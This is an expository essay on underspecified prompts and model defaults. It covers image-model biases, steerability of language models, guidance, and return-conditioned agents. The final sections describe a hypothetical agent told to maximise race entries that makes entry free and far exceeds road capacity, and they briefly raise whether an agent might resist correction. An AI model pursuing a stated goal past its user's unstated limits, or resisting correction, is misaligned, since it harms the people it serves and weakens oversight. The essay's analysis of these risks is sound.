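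Most of the bits missing from the prompt describe details like the position of each blade of grass. If the model replaced the field in the organiser's poster with a similar one, hundreds of thousands of bits would change and she wouldn't notice. Whether the bicycles are real or toys is a single bit, but getting it wrong would ruin the poster. Bits measure how much information it takes to specify a picture, while lost intent depends on U(x), how well the picture suits her, so the number of missing bits is a poor measure of how much intent was lost.

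The bit count also depends on what the receiver already has. With a deterministic sampler and a 32-bit seed, anyone who has the same model can rebuild the image from the seed and 300 bits of prompt. Everything else in the image comes from the model's weights, and so from its training.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* compares a prompt that specifies everything to the map in a Jorge Luis Borges story, which was useless because it was as large as the empire it showed. A good prompt has to leave things out. This becomes a problem when a person leaves out something that matters to them and the model's default differs from what they wanted.

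### Where defaults come from

*DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines a default as a distribution, such as the shares of grey, red and white cars among many pictures made from the prompt "a car". A car of any colour fits that prompt, so checking pictures against it one at a time can't detect a strange default.

The parts of an image that the prompt leaves open depend first on the training data. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) took captions about 20 common things, such as houses and flags, from three large English-language datasets and used a language model to work out which country each caption referred to. Among the captions that named a place, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0%, all of Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. A country's share correlated strongly with its economic output (0.82). The shares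 also depended heavily on the language of the captions, with South America accounting for 26.4% in Spanish. Most captions name no place, and people may be less likely to name a country when they photograph their own street, so the true shares could be somewhat different.

Later stages of development then alter these defaults. Guidance favours the commoner kinds of picture, and training on rewards or criticism can add a look that nobody requested, such as sunset light. Making a model faster can change its defaults as well. Yin and colleagues compared 14 sped-up models with the slower ones they were meant to replace, using 48 kinds of object, four wordings of each prompt and 64 pictures per prompt from each model. A vision-language model labelled the main colour, and they measured the distance between the two colour distributions:

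TV = ½ Σ |share in slow model − share in fast model|

Suppose the slow model makes 50% of its cars grey, 30% red and 20% blue, and the fast one makes 30% grey, 50% red and 20% blue. The distance is ½(0.2 + 0.2 + 0) = 0.2, equivalent to a fifth of the pictures changing colour. Small samples differ by chance even when the models are the same, so Yin and colleagues subtract an estimate of that noise.

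After this correction, the distances ranged from 0.054 to 0.303. Two of the speed-up methods, Turbo and DMD2, produced fewer grey objects and more in warm colours, while the fast version of FLUX did the opposite. Changes in CLIP similarity, aesthetic score and predicted human preference each explained less than 5% of the variation, so a developer who checked only those would probably miss the shift. Naming the colour in the prompt removed 74% to 90% of the shift. This helps people who know they care about the colour, but someone who has always got grey cars without asking for them could start getting red ones.

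When a language model rewrites the prompt, it adds defaults of its own. *Lens* calls rewriting standard practice, and its rewriter writes prompts like the captions used to train the image model, which average 109 words. Expanding a 30-word prompt to that length adds about 800 bits on the rough scale above, more than twice what the user supplied. If a service rewrites the prompt once and generates four images from the result, all four share whatever the rewriter added.

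Who makes these choices matters in copyright law. In the second part of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025), the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone, with the technology then generally available, don't give users enough control over a picture to make them its authors. Its example was a long prompt for a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading a newspaper. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, colouring or pose, so the system filled them in, and it also added a stray human hand holding the newspaper. The Office likened repeated prompting to re-rolling dice, though it accepted that a user's own drawing can keep its protection where it remains visible in the output. In March 2025 a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that copyright requires a human author, but it didn't decide how much prompting is enough because Stephen Thaler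 had named his machine as the only author. Authorship is also a separate matter from whether the picture suits the user, which it can do perfectly even if they controlled very little of it.

### Defaults for people and places

The best-documented defaults concern what people look like. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) gave the late January 2026 versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5 four phrases that most people would consider interchangeable, each followed by "photorealistic". The two models made 3,200 pictures, 400 per phrase each. The table gives the percentage that face-analysis software classified as men.

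| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

When the prompt doesn't specify a person's sex, the two models default to opposite sexes, and GPT Image 1.5 reverses its default when the prompt changes from "a human being" to "someone". A user would not expect the choice between those phrases to determine the person's sex.

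The software classified 96.4% of all the faces as white, with almost no difference between the models. That label is coarse, and the pictures were probably less uniform than the figure suggests, because Balestri also measured skin colour directly and found darker and more varied tones in Gemini's pictures than in GPT's. Make-up complicates these colour measurements, since blush on the cheeks counts as skin.

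Other audits suggest that this pattern extends beyond two American companies. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), every model tested overrepresented faces under 40, and most overrepresented white faces. Chinese models did much the same, and some failed to reflect the local population even when prompted in Chinese. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) tested images of objects, comparing results from prompts such as "a car" with results from prompts that also named an age group, a gender or an ethnicity. The images from the plain prompts mostly resembled those from prompts that named middle-aged people, white people or men.

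Models also have defaults for places. *GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 160,000 pictures that four open models made of ten ordinary things in 16 countries, from prompts like "a photo of a house in Nigeria". Gemini 2.5 Flash answered questions about each picture, and its answers matched people's 86% of the time. Stable Diffusion 3.5 gave 99% of Egyptian houses stone walls. Across the models, 77% of the cars in Nigeria were on dirt or gravel, while 85% of those in the United States were on paved roads. Pictures of India, Nigeria and Colombia showed more poverty and wear than those of Japan, the United Kingdom or the United States. FLUX.1's pictures tended to look wealthy and well kept but varied less.

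A model with a narrow default may still be able to produce other images. Beneduce, Luca and Lepri (2025), in *AI's Blind Spots*, prompted two models for street views of every American state, every state capital and simply "USA". When they named the states, the pictures differed in sensible ways, with deserts in the Southwest and mountains further north. The pictures for "USA" mostly showed big cities. Measured by the features of an image-recognition network, FLUX.1 schnell's "USA" images were about eight times as far from its Hawaii images as from its New Jersey images.

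The distances alone prove less than they seem to. Even a perfectly fair mixture of all 50 states would be further from Hawaii than from New Jersey, because Hawaii looks unlike most of the country. The city streets in the pictures are better evidence. The study also includes an example of a default settling an ambiguity, in which Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew Olympia, the capital of Washington State, with what looked like ancient Greek architecture.

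Whether a one-sided default serves users badly depends partly on how many pictures they get. Suppose 70% of users who type "an apple" want a red one and 30% want a green one. If the service returns one picture, a model that always draws red apples satisfies 70% of them, while a model that draws red apples 70% of the time satisfies 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. With four pictures per prompt, the first model still satisfies 70%, but the second gives 92% of users at least one apple of the colour they wanted. By the same arithmetic, someone who types "a human being" into GPT Image 1.5 hoping for a woman has about a 3% chance of getting at least one picture of a woman in a set of four.

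That person can type "a woman" instead. But Balestri is mainly concerned with how so many similar pictures of "a person" affect everyone else's idea of an ordinary person, which counting satisfied users doesn't measure.

### Letting the defaults run

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, found a way to let defaults build up until they are obvious. Their loop works like this:

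1. Stable Diffusion XL makes a picture from a prompt.
2. LLaVA, a vision-language model, describes the picture in at most 50 words.
3. The description becomes the next prompt, and the loop starts again.

The experiment started with 100 prompts that a search program had selected to be as different from one another as possible. Each prompt ran for 100 rounds at each of seven settings of the randomness in LLaVA's wording, for 700 runs in total. One run started with a prime minister poring over strategy documents. The scene changed to people reading in a library, then to the library's architecture, and finally to a luxurious red room.

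The other runs drifted in the same way. The size of the change from one round to the next levelled off after about 20 rounds, and the final descriptions fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and cities at night. Hintze and colleagues call the result "visual elevator music". More randomness made each step larger, but the runs still ended with much the same subjects.

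A simple model explains why this happens. Suppose each description keeps each detail with probability 0.9. An unusual detail, once dropped, is unlikely to come back, so its chance of surviving 20 rounds is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the description drops something common, like dramatic light, the image model may well put it back by default. After enough rounds, little remains except what the models add unprompted. Hintze and colleagues point to similar results with people, whose retellings of a story from memory drift towards what they already expect.

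The experiment exaggerates what an ordinary user faces, since most people send a prompt through the models only once. The number 12 is also approximate. It comes from a rule of thumb for choosing the number of groups, and the same rule gave 14 to 20 groups when applied to each randomness setting separately. The instructions also told LLaVA to describe each picture "in vivid, artistic terms", which probably helped produce the lighthouses.

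Hintze and colleagues also ran the loop 40 times with each of the 16 combinations of four image generators and four describing models, and the final pictures again fell into groups of similar images. The choice of describing model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how far the text moved per round, and the choice of image generator for only 0.2%. In this loop, at least, what the description left out mattered more than which model drew the picture. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) found that successive pictures in such a loop mostly became similar from the second round on. This shows that each loop settles quickly, but not that different loops end with similar pictures.

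### When is a question worth asking?

Instead of relying on a default, a system can ask. But questions take time, and the organiser would give up long before she had settled every cloud. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* therefore treats each question as a decision and values it by how much the answer should improve the outcome:

value of asking = E[best expected U after the answer] − best expected U now

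Here E is the average over the answers she might give.

Suppose the setting of the poster could be a field, a street, a racetrack or a beach, all equally likely, and that the right one is worth 10 points to the organiser and a wrong one nothing. A guess scores 2.5 points on average, and asking her scores 10 if she answers. If the interruption takes away 2 points, asking still gains 5.5, so the system should ask. Now suppose the default is a field and that this is right 90% of the time. Using the default scores 9 points on average, while asking scores 8 after the interruption, so the system should not ask.

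Good defaults make questions less necessary, and a system needs an estimate of how good its defaults are before it can choose which questions to ask.

The paper trains a language model, Qwen3-8B, to choose its questions this way. A program takes a very detailed description of a photograph, splits it into at least 20 details, hides 1 to 15 of them, and writes a natural request from the rest. A simulated user with the full description answers only what the model asks. The model then writes the final prompt, and its reward is the share of hidden details that the prompt contains. Training works much as in Flow-GRPO, with 32 attempts at each request.

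On 78 new descriptions, with one question allowed per hidden detail, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the hidden details and the trained one 78.2%. With no questions allowed, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6%. Training therefore improved the model's questions but not its guesses. Without questions, a language model's defaults matched the description about one time in seven. When the trained model could choose when to stop asking, it tended to stop too early.

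The gains with real people were much smaller. In a preregistered study, 76 participants tried to reproduce a photograph and could answer up to 15 questions before seeing the result. With the trained model, the final picture's similarity to the photograph rose by 0.016 over what the first prompt alone would have given. This was nearly twice the 0.0085 gain with the untrained model, but both gains are small on a scale that goes up to 1. Half of the first prompts already had 74 words or more, which left less to find out. The clearer benefit was that people answered 2.8 questions per picture instead of 4.9 and finished about a minute and a half sooner, even though the trained model's questions were longer.

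Adaptive Prompt Elicitation, the system that Wen and colleagues built, asks with pictures. For the hiker who wants an app icon, it shows an icon with mountains, one with boots and so on, all made from the same seed so that they differ mainly in the feature in question. A language model proposes the features and imagines many complete versions of what the user might want. The system then picks the question with the highest score:

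score = α × H, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the estimated probability that the user wants option i, and α measures how much the feature matters to the result. The entropy H is high when the system is very unsure of the answer.

This score only approximates the value of asking. With four equally likely settings, H is 2 bits. If one has a 90% chance and the others share the rest equally, H is about 0.63 bits, nearly a third as much. But the expected benefit of asking is less than a seventh as much (0.1 against 0.75), so entropy overstates the value of questions with a fairly safe default. The score also leaves out the burden of asking, so it can be used to rank questions but not to decide when the system should stop.

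In tests with simulated users on professional design tasks, one measure of similarity to the target picture averaged 0.471 with the original prompt and 0.513 after automatic rewriting. It rose to 0.596 when a language model chose its own questions to ask, and to 0.613 with the entropy score. Rewriting alone gave about 30% of the total improvement, and asking questions added nearly 60%. The entropy score added the small remainder, which is well within the margin of error.

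In the study with 128 participants, half used this system and half wrote their own prompts. The system's users rated the match between their intention and the result 19.8% higher (21.8 against 18.2 out of 28) and reported no more workload than the others. They found 53% of the questions useful.

### Wishes that form along the way

Both methods more or less assume that the user already has a wish and the system has to find it, but people often form their wishes by looking at options. One participant in Wen and colleagues' study started with a 21-word prompt for a large bedroom with a fireplace and a four-poster bed. Six rounds later, the prompt had 160 words and included pastel murals, pop art and strips of light under the furniture. Wen and colleagues think the participant discovered some of these preferences by comparing pictures. That seems right, since the participant's original intent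 probably didn't include lighting under the furniture.

A question that changes what the person wants is a serious problem for the value formula, which compares two outcomes using the same U. The person then has one U before the question and another after it, and the gain depends on which one you use. The training method avoids this by fixing the description in advance, so a question that gives someone a better idea earns no reward unless the idea was already in the description. The human study also kept the target on the screen throughout. The paper acknowledges that it didn't test changing preferences.

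The higher ratings for Adaptive Prompt Elicitation are hard to interpret. A language model writes the menu and the image generator makes the example pictures, so the options can reflect both models' defaults. Participants chose "Other" in fewer than 5% of their answers. Wen and colleagues suggest that the options covered most preferences, or that typing an alternative was too much trouble. Some participants may also have come to want something on the menu. The higher ratings could then mean that the pictures were closer to what participants originally wanted, that participants' preferences shifted to fit the pictures, or both. Having participants rate the result again a week later, next to pictures made from a different menu, would help to separate these explanations.

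The questions can still help someone who is undecided. The hiker who ends up happy with a mountain hasn't lost anything by starting without one in mind. But she can only come to want what she sees, so the options have to differ more than four ordinary samples from the same prompt would. Showing her a varied set of pictures first would probably work better than starting with a question in words.

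## Do the same limits hold when language models and agents are given goals?

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns pictures, but the central questions apply to any model that takes a condition: how much of the range of outputs a person can reach, how closely the result matches the request, and what else changes when the model follows the request more strongly.

### Which outputs can a person reach?

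*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, January 2026) uses control theory, the mathematics behind autopilots and thermostats, to treat a conversation with a model as a system to be steered. The conversation starts from an opening message x₀, the person sends a series of prompts u, and after each turn a program measures one property y of the output, such as how formal a text is.

The reachable set contains every value of y that some series of prompts can produce by turn t from one particular opening:

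R(x₀, t) = {y : some prompts u₀, …, u₍t−1₎ lead from x₀ to y}

The controllable set contains the values reachable from every opening. A single odd opening could rule out nearly every value, so Cheng and colleagues use a looser version. In their experiments, it contains the values reachable from at least 90% of openings.

Nobody can try every prompt, so they draw prompts at random and divide the range of y into N bins. Their guarantee is that a large enough sample will, with probability at least 1 − δ, hit every bin that comes up with probability p or more. The number of prompts has to be at least N and at least

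log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

With ten bins and both p and δ at 5%, that is 104 prompts. The guarantee assumes nothing about the model's inner workings, but it depends on which prompts the researcher draws. If the sample misses a bin, a better-designed prompt might still reach it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't apply to other prompts, openings or ways of measuring.

In one experiment, three small language models, with 3 to 4 billion parameters, wrote stories to a requested formality between 0 and 1. A neural network scored each story, and the next prompt gave the model both the requested score and the story's actual score. Without examples, none of the models covered the whole range within five turns, and all leaned towards formal text. With five examples in the first prompt, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still didn't. Even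 with exact feedback, the models often overshot the target instead of settling on it.

The examples may have helped mainly by explaining the scale. "A story of formality 0.3" means little to anyone who hasn't seen the scoring network's ratings, so some of the failure comes from an unnatural request. Cheng and colleagues also found that Qwen3-4B tended to pick the example closest to the requested score and change a few words, which gives the right score but is a narrow kind of control.

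Besides covering the range of formality, a model needs to be calibrated, meaning that its output comes close to what the person asked for. A model that ignored the request and chose a formality at random would still cover the whole range. Among Qwen models prompted without examples, both coverage and calibration improved with size, but the 14-billion-parameter model still missed by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random choice.

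Image models did no better. When asked for a specific number of one kind of object, from 0 to 20, on a white background, the best model, a fast version of FLUX, missed the count by a median of 3.52 across 80 kinds of object. Choosing at random would miss by about 7. When asked for a given colour saturation, two models produced images across the full range, but the saturation they delivered had a correlation below 0.1 with the saturation requested. In Vafa and colleagues' terms, the models were almost unsteerable even though the images were producible.

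These models are far less capable than the best current ones, and results varied a lot between tasks. For example, Qwen3-4B always produced an even or odd number when asked for one, but when asked for a particular average word length, it could be controlled over only 7% of the range. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how large the steerability gap is in the best models.

### Guidance for language models

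Classifier-free guidance transfers to text almost unchanged. A language model predicts one token at a time, and it can already predict with or without the prompt, because the program only has to leave the prompt out. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* combines the two predictions for each next token w:

log P̂(w) = log P(w | text so far) + γ [log P(w | prompt, text so far) − log P(w | text so far)]

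Suppose a user prompts a model for an enthusiastic answer. With the prompt, the model gives "Wow" a 2% chance of being the first word and "The" a 20% chance. Without the prompt, the chances are 0.1% and 25%. In ordinary sampling with the prompt, "The" is ten times as likely as "Wow". With guidance at γ = 3, "Wow" becomes about 62 times as likely as "The", because the prompt made "Wow" 20 times more likely and guidance cubes that ratio.

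The program rescales the probabilities at each position so that they add up to 1. Multiplying these rescaled probabilities together doesn't give the sharpened target distribution for the whole text, so a guided language model, like a guided image sampler, draws from a somewhat different distribution.

The costs look familiar too. This is how a small code-writing model, CodeGen-350M, did on 164 programming problems, at a low setting for randomness:

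| γ | Solved on one try | Solved at least once in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% | 22.0% |
| 1.1 | 11.8% | 20.1% |
| 1.5 | 10.9% | 18.3% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 17.6% |

A little guidance improves the model's chance of solving a problem on the first try, but a lot reduces it. The chance of solving the problem within 100 tries falls even with a little guidance, because guidance removes solutions that the model found only occasionally, just as it removes less common kinds of pictures.

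On school mathematics problems, stronger guidance made more answers end in the required format. Accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the format stayed correct. Guidance apparently amplifies a formatting instruction more easily than it amplifies correct reasoning.

Guidance did better at making a chatbot obey a standing instruction about style. The chatbot's default instruction served as the negative prompt, so guidance amplified only what the new instruction added. In 611 votes, people preferred the guided answer for following the instruction 75% of the time at γ = 3, and its relevance to the user's question didn't suffer until γ = 4. Guidance therefore has a useful range of strengths here, as it does with pictures. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, and later training has made language models much better at following instructions without guidance.

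### What else changes when one attribute changes

A person who asks for a harder text usually wants everything else to stay as it was. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured how often that happens. They describe a text by four numbers between 0 and 1: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. The original text is then a point z₀, the request is a point z\*, and the model's rewrite is a point ẑ. The error splits into two parts:

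miscalibration = (error along the requested direction) / (distance requested)

side effects = (error at right angles to it) / (distance actually moved)

Suppose someone wants the difficulty raised by 0.4, and the rewrite raises both difficulty and formality by 0.3. The miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. The rewrite has moved a straight-line distance of 0.42, so the side-effect score is 0.3/0.42, or 0.71.

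That made-up rewrite is about typical. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters had the lowest median side-effect score of the models tested, at 0.718, so its rewrites moved about as far in directions nobody had requested as in the requested one. When asked for harder text, without any mention of formality, it also made the text more formal. Hard texts are often formal, but the two measures can vary independently. The model's median total error was higher for requests that went against this association, such as harder but less formal text (0.535), than for requests that followed it (0.404).

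Between the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.455, while side effects dropped only slightly. Chang and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models. More detailed prompts didn't solve the problem either.

The 8-billion-parameter model could produce good rewrites. When the researchers took the best of its four attempts, the median error was 0.404, lower than the 0.429 for a single attempt by GPT-4.1. But they used the exact target to pick the best attempt, and a user would have to recognise it unaided.

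They also trained the 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on difficulty and formality only, rewarding closeness to the target. The average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, far below the 0.210 from picking the best of 128 attempts. The side-effect score hardly changed (0.147 before training, 0.160 after), though the untrained model had an unfair advantage because it copied 13% of the texts word for word. Rewarding only the absence of side effects lowered that score to 0.025 but raised miscalibration to 1.46, compared with 1 for leaving every text unchanged.

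Activation steering changes a language model's internal activations while it writes and, unlike a prompt, has an adjustable strength. DiffMean, one of the simplest versions, takes the average activations for texts that express a concept, subtracts the average for texts that don't, and adds a multiple of the difference to the model's activations. This is similar to guidance, which also multiplies a difference, in that case between predictions made with and without the condition.

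Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 ways of steering two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For methods with a strength setting, side effects generally grew along with the intended effect. A judge model scored how clearly the answers expressed the concept, how relevant they were to the question and how fluent they were, each from 0 to 2. These are the changes for three of the methods on the smaller model, in English:

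| Method | Concept | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short prompt written by a language model | +0.96 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| A-PSR, which learns where to steer harder | +1.31 | −0.48 | −0.07 |
| DiffMean | +0.31 | −0.27 | −0.26 |

A-PSR got more of the concept into the text than the prompt did, but lost over four times as much relevance. When Yang and colleagues combined eleven kinds of side effect, including damage to knowledge, mathematics and safety, every activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt also did more damage. In four other languages, DiffMean's effect on the concept stayed the same, but the loss of relevance more than doubled, to 0.61. Some weak interventions slightly improved other abilities.

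### Asking an agent for a high score

An agent chooses actions, and its outputs change what happens next. The usual way to train one is to let it act and reward good results. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, proposed treating the desired result as a condition instead. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the method works on recorded episodes:

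1. Label every step of each episode with the return-to-go, the total reward that was still to come.
2. Train a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the next action from the earlier returns-to-go, situations and actions.
3. To use the agent, enter the return you want and carry out the action it predicts.

Decision Transformer models p(x|c), where x is the agent's actions and c is a target score. The agent does what the recorded agents typically did in episodes that ended with that score. It matched or beat the best methods of its kind on Atari games and simulated movement tasks.

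The textbook names the inability to stitch trajectories, or combine parts of different recorded episodes, as the central limitation. Suppose one recorded commuter walks quickly to the station but misses the train by buying coffee, while another dawdles and takes a later train without stopping. The best plan is to walk quickly like the first commuter and board without stopping like the second, but no recorded episode earned the score this plan would. An agent that learned only which actions go with which scores has no example to follow when asked for that score.

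Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, found a worse problem, which arises even for scores that appear in the data. They describe a game with three actions, each of which the recorded player chose a third of the time. One action always pays 1. One of the two gambles pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. Among the episodes that ended with a return of exactly 1, two thirds came from the safe action and one third from lucky gambles. An agent asked for a return of 1 copies that mixture and earns

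⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) = −0.17

More data doesn't help, because the agent has learned the proportions correctly. The person meant "act so as to get 1" but conditioned the agent on "episodes that returned 1".

Asking for a higher return can make this worse. For example, another bet might win 5 half the time and lose 15 otherwise. Only that bet ever returns 5, so an agent asked for 5 always takes it and loses 5 on average.

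The effect also appeared in a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random. Paster and colleagues could get the return-conditioned agent to win at most 57% of games, and training it on all five million frames instead of 5% of them didn't improve its performance. To address this, they grouped episodes so that the groups differed in what the agent did and not in how lucky it was, then replaced each episode's return with its group's average. The agent trained on these averages won 81% of games. Much of the shortfall therefore came from a badly chosen condition, which the researchers could fix without a more capable network.

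Diffusion models can also plan this way. *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?* (Ajay, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced Decision Diffuser, which generates a sequence of future situations the way an image model generates a picture. A second network predicts the action that leads from the current situation to the next. The model is conditioned on a return scaled between 0 and 1. The user sets this to 1, and classifier-free guidance strengthens its effect. Across nine sets of simulated movement data, Decision Diffuser averaged 81.8 and Decision Transformer 74.7, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level.

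Decision Diffuser can also combine conditions by adding up their separate pushes:

ε̃ = ε(z, ∅) + γ Σᵢ [ε(z, cᵢ) − ε(z, ∅)]

Ajay and colleagues trained a diffusion model on demonstrations of a robot arm stacking blocks, each of which satisfied one rule, such as "block A is higher than block B". The model satisfied single rules 60% of the time. When asked for three blocks in a given order, which no demonstration had covered, it succeeded 64% of the time, although this is still a very short request.

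### When stronger guidance makes an agent better

There is one setting in which theory says that more guidance should deliver more of what the person wants. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, start from a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action a in each situation s. Call the policy learned from recorded behaviour π₀. The advantage A(s, a) is how much more reward an action leads to than the policy's average from the same situation. They prove that

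π(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s) f(A(s, a))^γ

earns at least as much as π₀ if f is never negative and never falls as the advantage rises. This has the same form as the sharpened target for images, with "this is a good action" in place of "this matches the prompt".

Unlike with pictures, f measures what the person wants, at least in the theorem. Suppose 90% of recorded travellers took the main road and half of those arrived on time, while the other 10% took the back road and all arrived on time. Here f is the chance of arriving on time. The last column shows what happens if the back road's perfect record was a mistake in the data and the road never gets anyone there on time.

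| γ | Takes the back road | On time, if the record is right | On time, if the record is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 59% | 41% |
| 3 | 47% | 74% | 26% |
| 10 | 99% | nearly 100% | under 1% |

Guidance acts on the estimate the same way in both cases, so whether stronger guidance helps depends on whether the estimate is right.

In the experiments, raising γ mostly helped. Frans and colleagues trained agents to reach goals in simulated mazes, ball games and manipulation tasks by imitating recorded behaviour, then raised γ from 1 to 3 without retraining. The success rate rose on 17 of 24 tasks, fell on 3 and stayed the same on 4, and the average rose from about 17% to 22%. Success rose from 4% to 30% in a giant maze, and from 13% to 37% at moving a single cube using camera images. At moving two cubes using camera images, it fell from 10% to 7%, a drop within the noise.

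In tests with a separately learned estimate of the advantage, stronger guidance improved performance up to a point and then made it worse. In theory, the strength shouldn't have mattered, because the agent used the simplest possible f, which is 1 for good actions and 0 for bad ones, and raising either number to a positive power changes nothing. Its effect suggests that part of the benefit comes from how the guided sampler distorts the distribution or compensates for an imperfect network, as Bradley and Nakkiran suggested for images.

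Frans and colleagues ran their tests only in simulation. They note that diffusion policies used to imitate demonstrations, including in robot control, typically don't use guidance to improve on those demonstrations. *ReGuide* (2026) moves toward this by guiding a diffusion policy with a model that learns from both successful and failed attempts to predict what each action will lead to. It then uses the results to update the policy itself. If the guidance contains a mistake, this kind of loop could build it into the policy, much as distillation builds an image model's guidance into its student.

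### From conditions to goals

The image results suggest a more general argument about giving goals to AI systems. It has four parts:

1. **Incomplete statement.** A person who gives a system a goal states only part of what they want.
2. **Learned reading.** The system interprets the statement through associations in its training data, and fills the gaps from them.
3. **Over-amplification.** Making the system pursue the goal harder strengthens that interpretation, including its mistakes, and does nothing for whatever the statement left out.
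4. **Transfer.** All this holds when the output is a series of actions instead of a picture.

If all four are true, pursuing a stated goal harder can't make up for stating it badly. Suppose the race organiser tells an agent to get as many entries as possible, but doesn't mention that the race has to cover its costs or that the road holds 300 riders. In the agent's training data, events that filled up quickly often had big discounts. An agent that pursues the goal mildly might make an early-bird offer, while one that pursues it to an extreme might make entry free and sign up 2,000 people.

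There is also good evidence outside images that models learn how to interpret a condition. Llama's output becomes more formal as well as harder when the condition is "harder", and an agent conditioned on a return of 1 imitates whatever people were doing when they got 1. The argument about over-amplification needs a qualification. Frans and colleagues show that strengthening the condition can deliver more of the intent when the condition is close to what the person wants and the system's estimate of it is fairly accurate. A goal such as reaching a marked spot in a maze leaves out little of what the person wants. The argument applies to goals that leave out more, and training on a proxy reward can amplify the stated part of such a goal even without guidance.

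### What the objections defeat

Failures in the learned reading are largely failures of capability, and better models will have fewer of them. Image models now get far more of a prompt right than they did in 2022, and Cheng and colleagues found that larger language models were easier to control. A current frontier model would probably do much better at their formality task than a model with 4 billion parameters. Side effects call for some caution because they have improved slowly and come from associations that a larger model learns too. Capability alone also doesn't fix an incomplete statement, since even a model that reads "as many entries as possible" perfectly will find no mention of the road.

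A capable language model can go beyond the words it is given. When planning a bike race, it can ask how many riders the road holds, or infer that the race has to pay for itself. An incomplete first prompt therefore doesn't set a fixed limit on how much intent gets through. Clarifying questions did help with image prompts, though less with real people than with simulated users. Questions and inference still leave out wishes the person doesn't yet have and details that nobody notices are missing. Inference also relies on what the model has learned people usually mean, so it works best for people who want what most others would want. Asking would work better for an organiser who would happily lose money to get the whole town cycling.

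An image model also stops once it has produced its picture. It doesn't gather resources, react to obstacles or keep going until it has met a target. We therefore can't argue by analogy from image models to agents. Image experiments can't show how often an agent will do something its user hates, or whether it would resist correction. Evidence about agents has to come from agents, and the experiments above cover only simulated games, mazes and robot tasks.

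An agent sees the results of its actions and can change course, which an image model can't do in the middle of a picture. The overshooting in Cheng and colleagues' conversations shows that feedback doesn't guarantee a correction, at least in small models. An agent's mistakes can also be harder to undo. The organiser can delete a bad poster and try again with little effort, but she can't as easily take back 2,000 free entries.
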